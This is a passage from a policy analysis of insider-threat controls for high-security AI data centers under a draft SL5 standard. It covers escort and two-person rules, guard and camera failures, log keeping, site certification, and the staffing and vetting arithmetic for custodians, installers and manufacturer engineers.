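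Escorting a visitor in a data hall is harder in another respect. Digital escorts entered every command themselves, so they could refuse, and the system kept an exact copy. In a hall, the visitor does the work while the escort watches from behind, perhaps without a clear view into the server. The difference disappears when a manufacturer's engineer runs diagnostic software, because the escort then watches commands scroll past and has the same problem as the escorts at Microsoft. A site can reduce this risk by allowing only diagnostic software that its own engineers have tested and signed.

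### Pairs who stop checking

Two-person rules are standard for nuclear weapons, but governments publish little about how well people follow them. Most of the public evidence comes from inquiries after something went wrong, so it overrepresents failures.

In the best-known failure, in August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, believing the missiles were unarmed. Several teams should have checked the missiles but did not, and each could assume that another had done the job properly. A member of the aircrew inspected only the wing whose missiles really were unarmed. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and nobody realized for about 36 hours that the warheads had left their bunker. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that missile launch crews, who work underground in pairs, had twice that year left a blast door open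 while one of the two officers slept.

Fatigue makes this worse, even for people who are trying. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how well people could watch for small, rare signals, a task he modeled on military radar work. Their performance fell noticeably within the first half hour. An escort's task is similar, because almost every visit is innocent and a repair can take more than an hour.

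Hospitals have measured double-checking more carefully than the military has, at least in published work. A 2020 review of 13 studies found insufficient evidence that having two nurses check a medicine prevents more errors than having one. The nurses weren't looking for a dishonest colleague, so the result applies only partly to data centers. The review still suggests that the second person adds little if they just agree with the first. The escort and the technician could instead each read the serial number and enter it without seeing the other's entry.

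Collusion is harder to study because successful pairs don't report themselves. The main defense is that a thief has to approach a colleague, who might go to the police, as the Tesla worker did. NIST's discussion of dual authorization also suggests rotating people's duties. If two of a site's 40 custodians are colluding and the site picks a random pair for each of 15 repairs a day, they would wait about 52 days on average to be on a job together, because there are 780 possible pairs. With 400 custodians, the wait would be more than 14 years. But real rosters are less random. If both belong to a shift of ten people that does five repairs, the average wait would be about nine shifts. Even then, they couldn't choose the machine, because the software assigns it.

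Adding custodians also adds potential thieves. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in 2004. He wrote that extra guards can also make everyone on duty less careful because they count on the others. An older US military manual for buildings that hold its most restricted programs ended a two-person rule and let one person staff them, with some limits. The SL5 draft is stricter on this point.

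### Guards and camera operators

The guards who enforce these rules are insiders too, and the draft gives them a lot of discretion. NIST notes that the interlocking doors can run automatically or rely partly on guards, who decide how many people enter the space between the doors. A guard who can override the doors could let someone in without a badge. A camera operator knows which corners are out of view and may be able to delete a recording. Neither needs technical knowledge to help thieves, as the Icelandic burglary showed.

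Guards can also fail together. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Exelon ran, filmed colleagues asleep in the room where they were supposed to be ready to respond to an attack. The guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut. Months earlier a former Wackenhut manager had written to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about sleeping guards. The commission passed the complaint to Exelon, which found nothing to support it. After the video reached a television station, Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract and employed the guards at the plant directly. This counts somewhat in favor of direct employment, since the company clearly thought it would help, but Exelon had also failed to confirm the earlier complaint.

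Cameras and alarms work only if people maintain them and take them seriously. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores weapons-grade uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that an important camera had been out of order for months and that guards were used to false alarms. One officer heard the activists hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance. The inspector general had also reported in 2004 that Y-12 guards had seen simulations of a mock attack before the exercise meant to test them.

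A developer can limit what one guard can do by dividing duties. The person who watches the screens shouldn't be able to open doors or erase footage, and another team should control the system that records the guards' movements. NPSA recommends monitoring people throughout their employment because their circumstances change, and this applies to guards as well as engineers.

The SL5 draft bans "collaborative computing devices" from Red Zones and lists cameras and microphones among them. The ban may be aimed at webcams, but the wording could also cover fixed security cameras. A camera could be a way for data to leave the hall, but without one, the main witnesses to a repair are the custodians who took part in it. The draft requires motion sensors, which can show that somebody was in the room but not what they did. A camera wired to a recorder inside the Red Zone might be an acceptable compromise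 if someone other than the custodians on duty reviewed the footage.

The draft requires guards to respond to alarms within five minutes where protected material is in the open, but the escort rule makes no exception for guards or firefighters. Either some guards need SenL-5, or the site has to plan for unescorted people in the hall during emergencies, when confusion would make a theft easier to hide.

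### Who writes the rules and keeps the logs

An owner can set its own rules, including those for escorts, and change them when problems arise. An operator can offer one customer stricter rules in one hall, but that customer would have to pay for custodians who are idle between repairs, and the site would still have the same guards at the gate.

In a colocation facility, the operator and the tenant each keep some of the logs. This makes the logs harder to compare but also harder to falsify, because a thief on the operator's staff would have difficulty changing both sets. A company that owns its data center holds both sets, so a few of its own administrators may be able to edit every record. It can create the same separation by giving copies to a team, or another company, that has no role at the site. The SL5 draft calls for tamper-evident logs of attestation checks, and a developer could apply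 the same technique to its door records.

An owner should also learn of a breach first, since its own staff would find it. A tenant depends on what the operator chooses, or is required by contract, to disclose. The US military can set its own security requirements and has the staff to enforce them, yet top officials said they hadn't known about Microsoft's digital escorts. Microsoft had said it disclosed the arrangement, but ProPublica found no mention of its operations in China or of foreign engineers in a security plan the company submitted in 2025. A former Insight Global contractor complained to the Defense Department in 2024, and the inspector general of the department's IT agency referred the matter to management and closed the case. A small AI developer renting space would have far less power to find out who was supervising whom.

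An owner may know about a breach and not disclose it, which would leave its investors, its customers and the government uninformed, as the Pentagon was.

### Who certifies the site

Under government rules, an official outside a secure room's day-to-day management approves the room. Thiergart and colleagues borrow the construction rules but let the developer's chief security officer or the site's security manager give the approval. They list as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

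The security chief knows the building and the model, and can approve a hall without waiting months for an inspector. But a security chief works for executives who want the hall to open, and a site manager would be approving their own work. The conflict of interest is strongest in the first months, when an unfinished room delays a very expensive training run. The manager would then be tempted to approve the room and promise to fix the doors later.

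An outside checker has less reason to give way, but it must look at more than documents. A third-party auditor and the government both reviewed Microsoft's cloud, but neither review brought the escorts to the attention of senior Pentagon officials. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the vague description in Microsoft's filing may have misled the third parties responsible for security screening. A checker in a GPU hall should therefore arrive unannounced, follow a repair from order to disposal, and question the escort about what the engineer is doing. It could also plant errors, such as a spare part with the wrong serial number, and measure how long staff take to notice. Nobody should warn the guards before these tests, given what happened at Y-12.

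The checker also needs an agreed standard to check against. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that labs and operators have to improvise their own controls and lack a consistent basis for assessing them. NIST's draft guidance leaves out personnel and is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that NIST publications have often become requirements in federal contracts. NIST (2026) had Thiergart present the SL5 draft at a July workshop on AI data center security, which also included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. The SL5 draft extends NIST's own controls, but its place on the agenda isn't an endorsement.

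Government inspectors would be the strongest choice for SL5, since they may know about threats that a private auditor doesn't, but developers might resist giving them access to commercial sites. A weaker option is to require regular reports on whether the controls work. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that the December 2025 law requires the defense secretary to brief congressional committees by June 2026 and then every year for three years, including on security incidents and the effectiveness of controls. If developers had a similar duty, someone outside the company would at least learn that an escort had stopped a visit or that the logs hadn't matched.

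## How many vetted people a campus needs, and where the supply runs out

Escorts, two-person teams and yearly rescreening only work if a developer has enough vetted people to carry them out. AI companies don't seem to publish how many they have. The estimates here therefore use measured inputs where they exist and assumed ones elsewhere.

### The repair team

The number of people a campus needs for repairs is:

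staff = accelerators × visits per accelerator per year × hours per visit × people present ÷ working hours per person per year

If 100,000 accelerators each need 0.2 visits a year, and each visit takes two people 1.5 hours, repairs take 20,000 visits and 60,000 hours of work a year. A 40-hour week is 2,080 hours a year, or perhaps 1,700 after holidays, sickness and training. The campus then needs about 35 people for repairs, and a campus with a million accelerators needs about 353.

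Published failure rates give some check on the 0.2. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* calculates from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run that about 9% of GPUs would fail in a year. Lablup quotes an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. The table keeps the other inputs fixed.

| Source of the rate | Events per accelerator a year | Repair staff for 100,000 accelerators |
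|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 0.2 | 35 |
| Lablup's own cluster, all 17 events | 0.22 | 40 |
| Estimate quoted by Lablup, one failure every 30 minutes | 0.18 | 31 |
| Tom's Hardware, GPU and memory failures | 0.09 | 16 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, hardware interruptions | 0.08 | 14 |
| IBM, in *ReviveMoE*, 2 to 5% a month, if of servers | 0.03 to 0.075 | 5 to 13 |
| Ten to twenty repairs a day on the example campus | 0.04 to 0.07 | 6 to 13 |

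So 0.2 is close to the rate of interruptions from all causes in a large training job. Resets clear many of those interruptions, so the lower rows are probably closer to the number of faults that need a technician. But one fault can take several visits, because reseating a part often doesn't fix it. A settled fleet might need 0.07 to 0.15 visits per accelerator.

A new fleet could need far more repair staff. The cluster in the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* initially had a daily failure rate of 2%, or about 0.9 failures per accelerator a year if the percentage refers to servers. At that rate, the same campus would need about 160 repair staff in its first months.

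Network faults add little to the total. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites Alibaba's figure that 0.057% of the links between a server's network card and its first switch fail each month. With one such link per accelerator, the campus would have about 57 failures a month, or 0.007 per accelerator a year. Including links higher up in the network would raise this, perhaps several times over, but network repairs would still be a fraction of the work on servers.

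The length of a visit is the least certain number, because no public source seems to measure it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes clusters with thousands of GPUs, reports that every repaired machine must pass a 2 to 2.5 hour test before it returns to service. If the pair had to wait beside the machine for the result, a visit would take nearly four hours and the team would grow from 35 to about 88. The pair could instead leave and return only if the test failed.

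Some of these people also have to be good at diagnosis. Wen and colleagues report that on a newly introduced type of Google's own accelerator, the repair software could diagnose only 82.8% of cases by itself, leaving about 17% for experts, compared with 6% on the older H100 servers. New hardware therefore needs more of the experienced people, who are the hardest to hire.

### Two people in every zone

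The draft SL5 standard may require more people than the repairs do. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorized people in a Red Zone at all times. Taken literally, that means staffing every zone day and night, even when nothing breaks. Keeping two people in one zone for all 8,760 hours of a year takes 17,520 hours of work, or about 10.3 people, so ten zones need about 103.

The people on these posts could do the repairs themselves. On a campus of 100,000 accelerators in ten zones, the ten pairs provide 480 hours of work a day, and 20,000 repair visits a year would take about 164 of those hours. A few more repairs therefore wouldn't require more staff, but another zone would require ten more people. A zone needs about 29,000 accelerators before repairs keep its pair fully busy at the assumed repair rate, or about 83,000 at 0.07 visits per accelerator a year.

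| Input | Assumed value | Low value and resulting staff | High value and resulting staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per accelerator a year | 0.2 | 0.04: 7 people | 0.6: 106 people |
| Hours per visit | 1.5 | 0.5: 12 people | 4: 94 people |
| People present | 2 | 1: 18 people | 4: 71 people |
| Working hours per person a year | 1,700 | 1,900: 32 people | 1,500: 40 people |
| Zones with a pair around the clock | 10 | 1: 10 people | 40: 412 people |

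The high value for visits is IBM's 5% a month, assuming that percentage refers to accelerators. The first four rows give the size of the repair team, and the last gives the number of people on watch. The number of zones, which the developer chooses, has the widest range.

Dividing a campus into more, smaller zones puts fewer machines within each custodian's reach and limits what one dishonest pair could access, but each added zone requires ten more salaries. An owner can choose the number and size of zones when it plans the building.

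It is also unclear whether the draft requires someone to be there at all times. Its alarm rules set a slower response time for unoccupied rooms where the sensitive material is locked in approved containers, so Thiergart and colleagues evidently expect some rooms to be empty. But a running server isn't a locked container, and the draft doesn't cover that case. If two people had to be present only when someone was inside, a campus could leave its halls locked and empty at night.

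Locking the zones at night would probably save money. At an assumed $100,000 a year for each person, staffing ten zones for 12 hours a day instead of 24 saves about $5.2 million a year. A $300,000 server that lasts five years costs about $164 a day. If half of the 20,000 visits were needed at night and were delayed by six hours on average, the idle servers would cost about $410,000 a year. The lost income might be several times that, but it would have to be more than twelve times as much to justify the night shift.

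Repairs can usually wait. Cui projects that large clusters need 5 to 20% spare capacity to absorb GPU failures. At 55 visits a day, delaying every repair by a day would idle another 55 servers, or 0.4% of the campus. A developer short of vetted people could therefore slow repairs before using unvetted technicians, as long as it had bought the spare capacity.

### The queue for vetting

People leave, and their replacements have to pass vetting before they can work alone. The number of people waiting at any time is:

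people in the queue = staff × yearly turnover × vetting time in years

A campus with a million accelerators needs a repair team of roughly 350. With 30% annual turnover and six months of vetting, about 53 people are being vetted at any time. If one candidate in five failed, that number would grow to about 66. If the developer starts looking for a replacement only when someone resigns, about one post in seven will be empty. It can avoid this by hiring 53 people in advance and giving them work outside the data hall while they are vetted. Thiergart and colleagues also allow provisional access during vetting, with extra controls that they leave to a separate document.

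The 30% is a guess. *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), from Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators, doesn't give a yearly turnover rate, but it reports that three-quarters of the workers who left enterprises' own data centers in 2025 had been there for more than three years. If people leave at a constant rate t, the share of leavers with more than three years' service is e^(-3t), so 75% implies a rate of about 10% a year. This is rough, because the survey asked managers how long leavers typically stayed, and only 120 enterprise respondents answered. Most of them probably ran ordinary corporate data centers.

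Colocation companies have had higher turnover than enterprises for years, even though they offer more mentoring and shorter shifts. Junior technicians, who are the most likely to be at the rack, leave most often. In Uptime Institute's survey (2025), 57% of respondents listed junior and mid-level operations roles among those with the highest turnover.

| Yearly turnover among 350 staff | Two months of vetting | Six months | Eight months |
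|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 waiting | 18 waiting | 23 waiting |
| 30% | 18 waiting | 53 waiting | 70 waiting |

A contractor's top-secret clearance recently took about eight months. Even the worst case in the table is 70 people, and a company that can afford a million accelerators could easily pay them to wait.

Rescreening staff takes more work than vetting replacements for people who leave. If all 350 people need new checks every 13 months, the vetting office handles about 323 repeat cases a year, compared with 105 new ones at 30% turnover. At an assumed 20 hours a case, mostly for interviews, the combined caseload requires five full-time investigators.

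Opening day is harder still, because the developer has to fill every post at once. It would have to recruit all 350 people at least six months early, which would cost about $17.5 million in wages. That is less than 0.05% of the $37.5 billion that a million accelerators would cost, at $300,000 for each eight-accelerator server. But the investigators would have 7,000 hours of work in half a year, enough for about eight people. A developer opening ten such campuses at once would need more than 80 investigators, most of whom would have much less to do afterwards.

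Growth also lengthens the vetting queue. A company with 350 staff that doubles its headcount every year has to start vetting about 145 people now for the posts it will add in the next six months, on top of replacements for those who leave. With 30% turnover, its queue would be about 200 people, compared with 53 if it weren't growing. SpaceX plans to grow much faster than that.

### Crews who stay for six weeks

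If vetting takes six months, it is a small burden for a technician who stays for years but a large one for an installer who stays for weeks.

| Group | Assumed time on site | Weeks of vetting per week of work |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent technician, 30% turnover | 3.3 years | 0.15 |
| Builder | 6 months | 1 |
| Installer fitting out a new campus | 13 weeks | 2 |
| Installer replacing the servers in one hall | 6 weeks | 4.3 |

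Installers can work on other jobs while they wait to be vetted, but their employer has to name them half a year ahead and then keep them free for the right weeks. Cabling contractors move people between jobs all the time, so an installer may be working in another state by the time the vetting is done.

The number of installers depends on how fast the developer wants the hall back. Suppose, as a guess, that it takes ten hours of labor to remove, replace, cable and test one server. A hall with 1,250 servers, a tenth of the example campus's total, would need 12,500 hours. About 42 people working 50 hours a week could finish in six weeks. If each escort can watch five installers, the hall needs nine escorts on every shift, when it normally has two custodians. Fitting out all ten halls in the 13 weeks before opening would take about 190 installers and 38 escorts, at a time when the campus has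 hardly any experienced custodians.

Construction workers far outnumber permanent staff. News reports in 2025 put the workforce building the Abilene campus at more than 6,000, and Meta has said it expected about 5,000 construction workers at Hyperion's peak and roughly 500 permanent jobs. Deep vetting isn't realistic for thousands of people who change with each stage of the work, and escorting them with one custodian for every five workers would take a thousand custodians or more at each site.

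The practical alternative is to keep these crews away from anything protected. A wall and a separate gate can do this for a hall under construction. For a refresh, the developer can clear the hall first, as it would for batch repairs, then inspect and reapprove it once the crew leaves. Inspectors, who have to find anything the crew left behind, then become the scarce resource instead of escorts. Clearing the hall also leaves it empty for weeks. If the $300,000 cost of a server is spread over five years, 1,250 idle servers cost about $1.4 million a week, which gives the developer a reason to hurry both the crew and the inspection.

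If servers last five years, the example campus replaces 2,500 a year, enough work for about 15 full-time installers on average. The work comes in bursts, so few owners would keep 15 people for it. A campus with a million accelerators would replace 25,000 servers a year, which could keep almost 150 installers busy if it refreshed one hall after another. At that size, a developer could employ a permanent crew and vet its members once, as it does other technicians. However, chips tend to arrive in large deliveries, so the schedule would rarely be this smooth.

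A contractor could achieve much the same thing by using one vetted crew at many companies' sites. If every developer accepted the same screening, an installer who worked all year would need at most half a week of vetting for each week of work, and less in later years. Nuclear plants do this with their temporary crews, but competing AI developers would first have to agree on a standard.

### Engineers from the manufacturer

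Field engineers pose a smaller version of the same problem. If one visit in ten on the example campus needed two of the manufacturer's engineers for 1.5 hours each, those 2,000 visits would take 6,000 hours a year, enough work for three or four people. But if the campus wanted a vetted pair available at any hour, the manufacturer would have to keep about ten people there. It might agree to do this for a big customer and charge for the six or so extra people. At a million accelerators, the same share of visits would need about 35 engineers, and a dedicated vetted team would make sense for both companies.

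Smaller customers seem to have little bargaining power with repair vendors. *SIGMA* describes a cluster of newly released accelerators where automation cut the average time to return a faulty machine to the pool from about 55 hours to 5 during 2025, but the pace of actual repairs still depended on the outside vendor's schedule. A customer that already waits for the next available engineer is poorly placed to ask for a particular one, especially one who must first spend six months in vetting.

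It is unknown whether manufacturers would refuse to send vetted or named engineers. They don't publish which customers, if any, get them, and companies that have asked have no reason to say so. If a manufacturer did refuse, the developer would need its own custodians to escort every visit. Assigning two custodians to each of the 2,000 visits would take another 6,000 hours a year, which the pairs already on duty could absorb. The larger problem would be security, because the person using tools in the hall would be the one the developer knew least about.

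### Too few technicians, in the wrong places

Developers would be looking for vetted people in a market where qualified staff are already hard to find. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 53% of operators reported difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% in 2025. The survey covered more than 800 owners and operators in April and May, most of whom run conventional facilities. The largest skills gaps were in electrical work and junior operations, each named by 38% of respondents. The share naming electrical work had risen 13 percentage points since 2023.

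In the same survey, 28% said competitors had hired away some of their staff. That figure counts operators rather than workers who left, so it doesn't support the 30% turnover assumed above. Donnellan and colleagues describe retention problems as broadly flat, while hiring is getting harder. Uptime Institute's *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis* (2025) also ranks hiring among the three greatest challenges of 2025, and almost a quarter of respondents named retention.

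Pay is rising as a result. More than half of the operators in the 2025 staffing survey had increased salary spending over the previous year. Hourly maintenance and installation workers earn about 42% more at data centers than in similar jobs elsewhere, according to figures from the hiring website Indeed cited in the Journal's Ashburn report in the Hindustan Times. Digital Realty's entry-level engineers can make about $66,000, and average pay for experienced ones can exceed $120,000. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* reports that some senior roles now pay up to $300,000.

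An AI developer could outbid nearly any other employer for these workers. Paying each of 350 people an extra $50,000 a year would cost $17.5 million, which is trivial compared with the price of the chips. It would also give a bribed technician more to lose, although someone earning $150,000 can still have debts. But a campus that raises pay would mostly hire people away from other campuses, and they would have to be vetted again unless the new employer trusted the previous one's checks. Higher pay would take several years to increase the total number of trained people.

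Repairing ten million accelerators would take only about 3,500 people at the assumed rates, and fewer at the measured ones. According to the Journal's report, the American build-out is expected to need tens of thousands of data center workers overall. The difficulty is finding a few hundred people in one county who can pass vetting by a certain date.

Much of the new capacity is in places with no data center workforce. According to JLL, a real estate company cited by IT Brew, 77% of the capacity under construction is in "frontier markets" outside the traditional hubs. Compu Dynamics, a data center contractor in Virginia, gets requests for work in South Dakota, where its chief operating officer says "we don't have people there". Contractors like this one have to send traveling crews, who are hard to vet because they have lived in so many places.

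A campus owner or operator can train local people instead. Applied Digital hired up to 85% of the employees for its campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, a town of about 1,100 people, locally and trained them in-house and through courses from equipment vendors and nearby colleges. It had to persuade the senior staff, roughly 15%, to leave other companies and move there. Its chief executive told IT Brew that training can't provide experience.

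Local hiring has mixed effects on security. A technician who grew up nearby is easier to check, has fewer other data centers to leave for, and probably works under someone who knows the family. But in a small town, the two people on a shift may be cousins or share a mortgage, which weakens a rule that relies on one reporting the other. Random pairing helps less when everybody knows everybody. Senior staff, whom the campus recruits from competitors, have the broadest access and the shortest record with their new employer.

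### One campus or hundreds of sites

An operator with many sites has far more staff in total than a developer with one campus, but it has to staff each site separately. The table assumes 0.2 visits per accelerator and one pair in every zone around the clock. Because the pairs also do the repairs, the staff needed is the larger of the number required for the visits and the number required to cover the zones.

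| Arrangement | Repair staff | Staff to keep a pair in each zone | Staff needed per 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 10,000 accelerators, one zone | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| One campus, 100,000 accelerators, ten zones | 35 | 103 | 10 |
| One campus, 100,000 accelerators, two zones | 35 | 21 | 3.5 |
| One campus, a million accelerators, ten zones | 353 | 103 | 3.5 |
| 100 sites with 10,000 accelerators each | 353 | 1,031 | 10 |

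Spreading a million accelerators over 100 sites nearly triples the number of vetted people needed, which matters for developers that run copies of finished models close to their users. Ordinary staffing also falls far short of the draft's requirements. A former director at NTT Global Data Centers told IT Brew that he had about 150 people for seven buildings, or about 21 each, so keeping one vetted pair on site around the clock would take half of a building's staff.

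At a small site, an operator can share a pair between several customers' rooms and divide the cost. A developer with its own 10,000-accelerator site would pay for ten people but have enough repair work for only one to four of them. Sharing saves money only if the pair can leave one customer's room empty to work in another's, which the draft allows only on its looser reading. Sharing also gives the same two people access to competitors' machines.

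An operator with many sites close together can also cover vacancies with a proportionally smaller reserve. A site with ten custodians and 30% annual turnover will lose one or two on average during a six-month vetting period, with about a 19% chance of losing three or more. To be 98% sure of a full roster, it needs four vetted people in reserve, or 40% of its staff. A group of 350 custodians will lose about 53 on average and needs about 67 in reserve, or 19%. The operator can pool its reserves across a cluster like northern Virginia, where a custodian can drive to another building, but not between Virginia and North Dakota.

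Larger operators can also spread some costs across sites. One legal team can write the vetting rules for every site, and experienced managers can move to a new building for its first year. A developer with a single campus bears these costs alone, but it can raise pay and tighten the rules for a few hundred people without doing so for thousands who look after ordinary corporate servers.

A developer's own team probably starts to make economic sense somewhere between 30,000 and 80,000 accelerators in a zone, when there are enough repairs to keep two technicians busy around the clock. Below that, an operator is usually cheaper. Above it, the developer has enough work for its technicians but still relies on outsiders for refreshes and difficult repairs. At around a million accelerators on one campus, the developer can also support a permanent installation crew and ask the manufacturer for a dedicated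 team, and it needs about the same share of people in reserve as a large operator. These thresholds depend on the assumed length of a visit as much as on anything else, and they could be off by a factor of two or three.

A larger group is also more likely to include someone dishonest. If one vetted custodian in 1,000 works for a foreign service, a team of 350 has about a 30% chance of including at least one. An operator with Digital Realty's 300 or so data centers would need about 3,100 custodians to keep one pair on duty in each, and a group that size would have about a 95% chance. One recruit could reach only one site at a time, but that would be enough to steal a model if every site held a copy.
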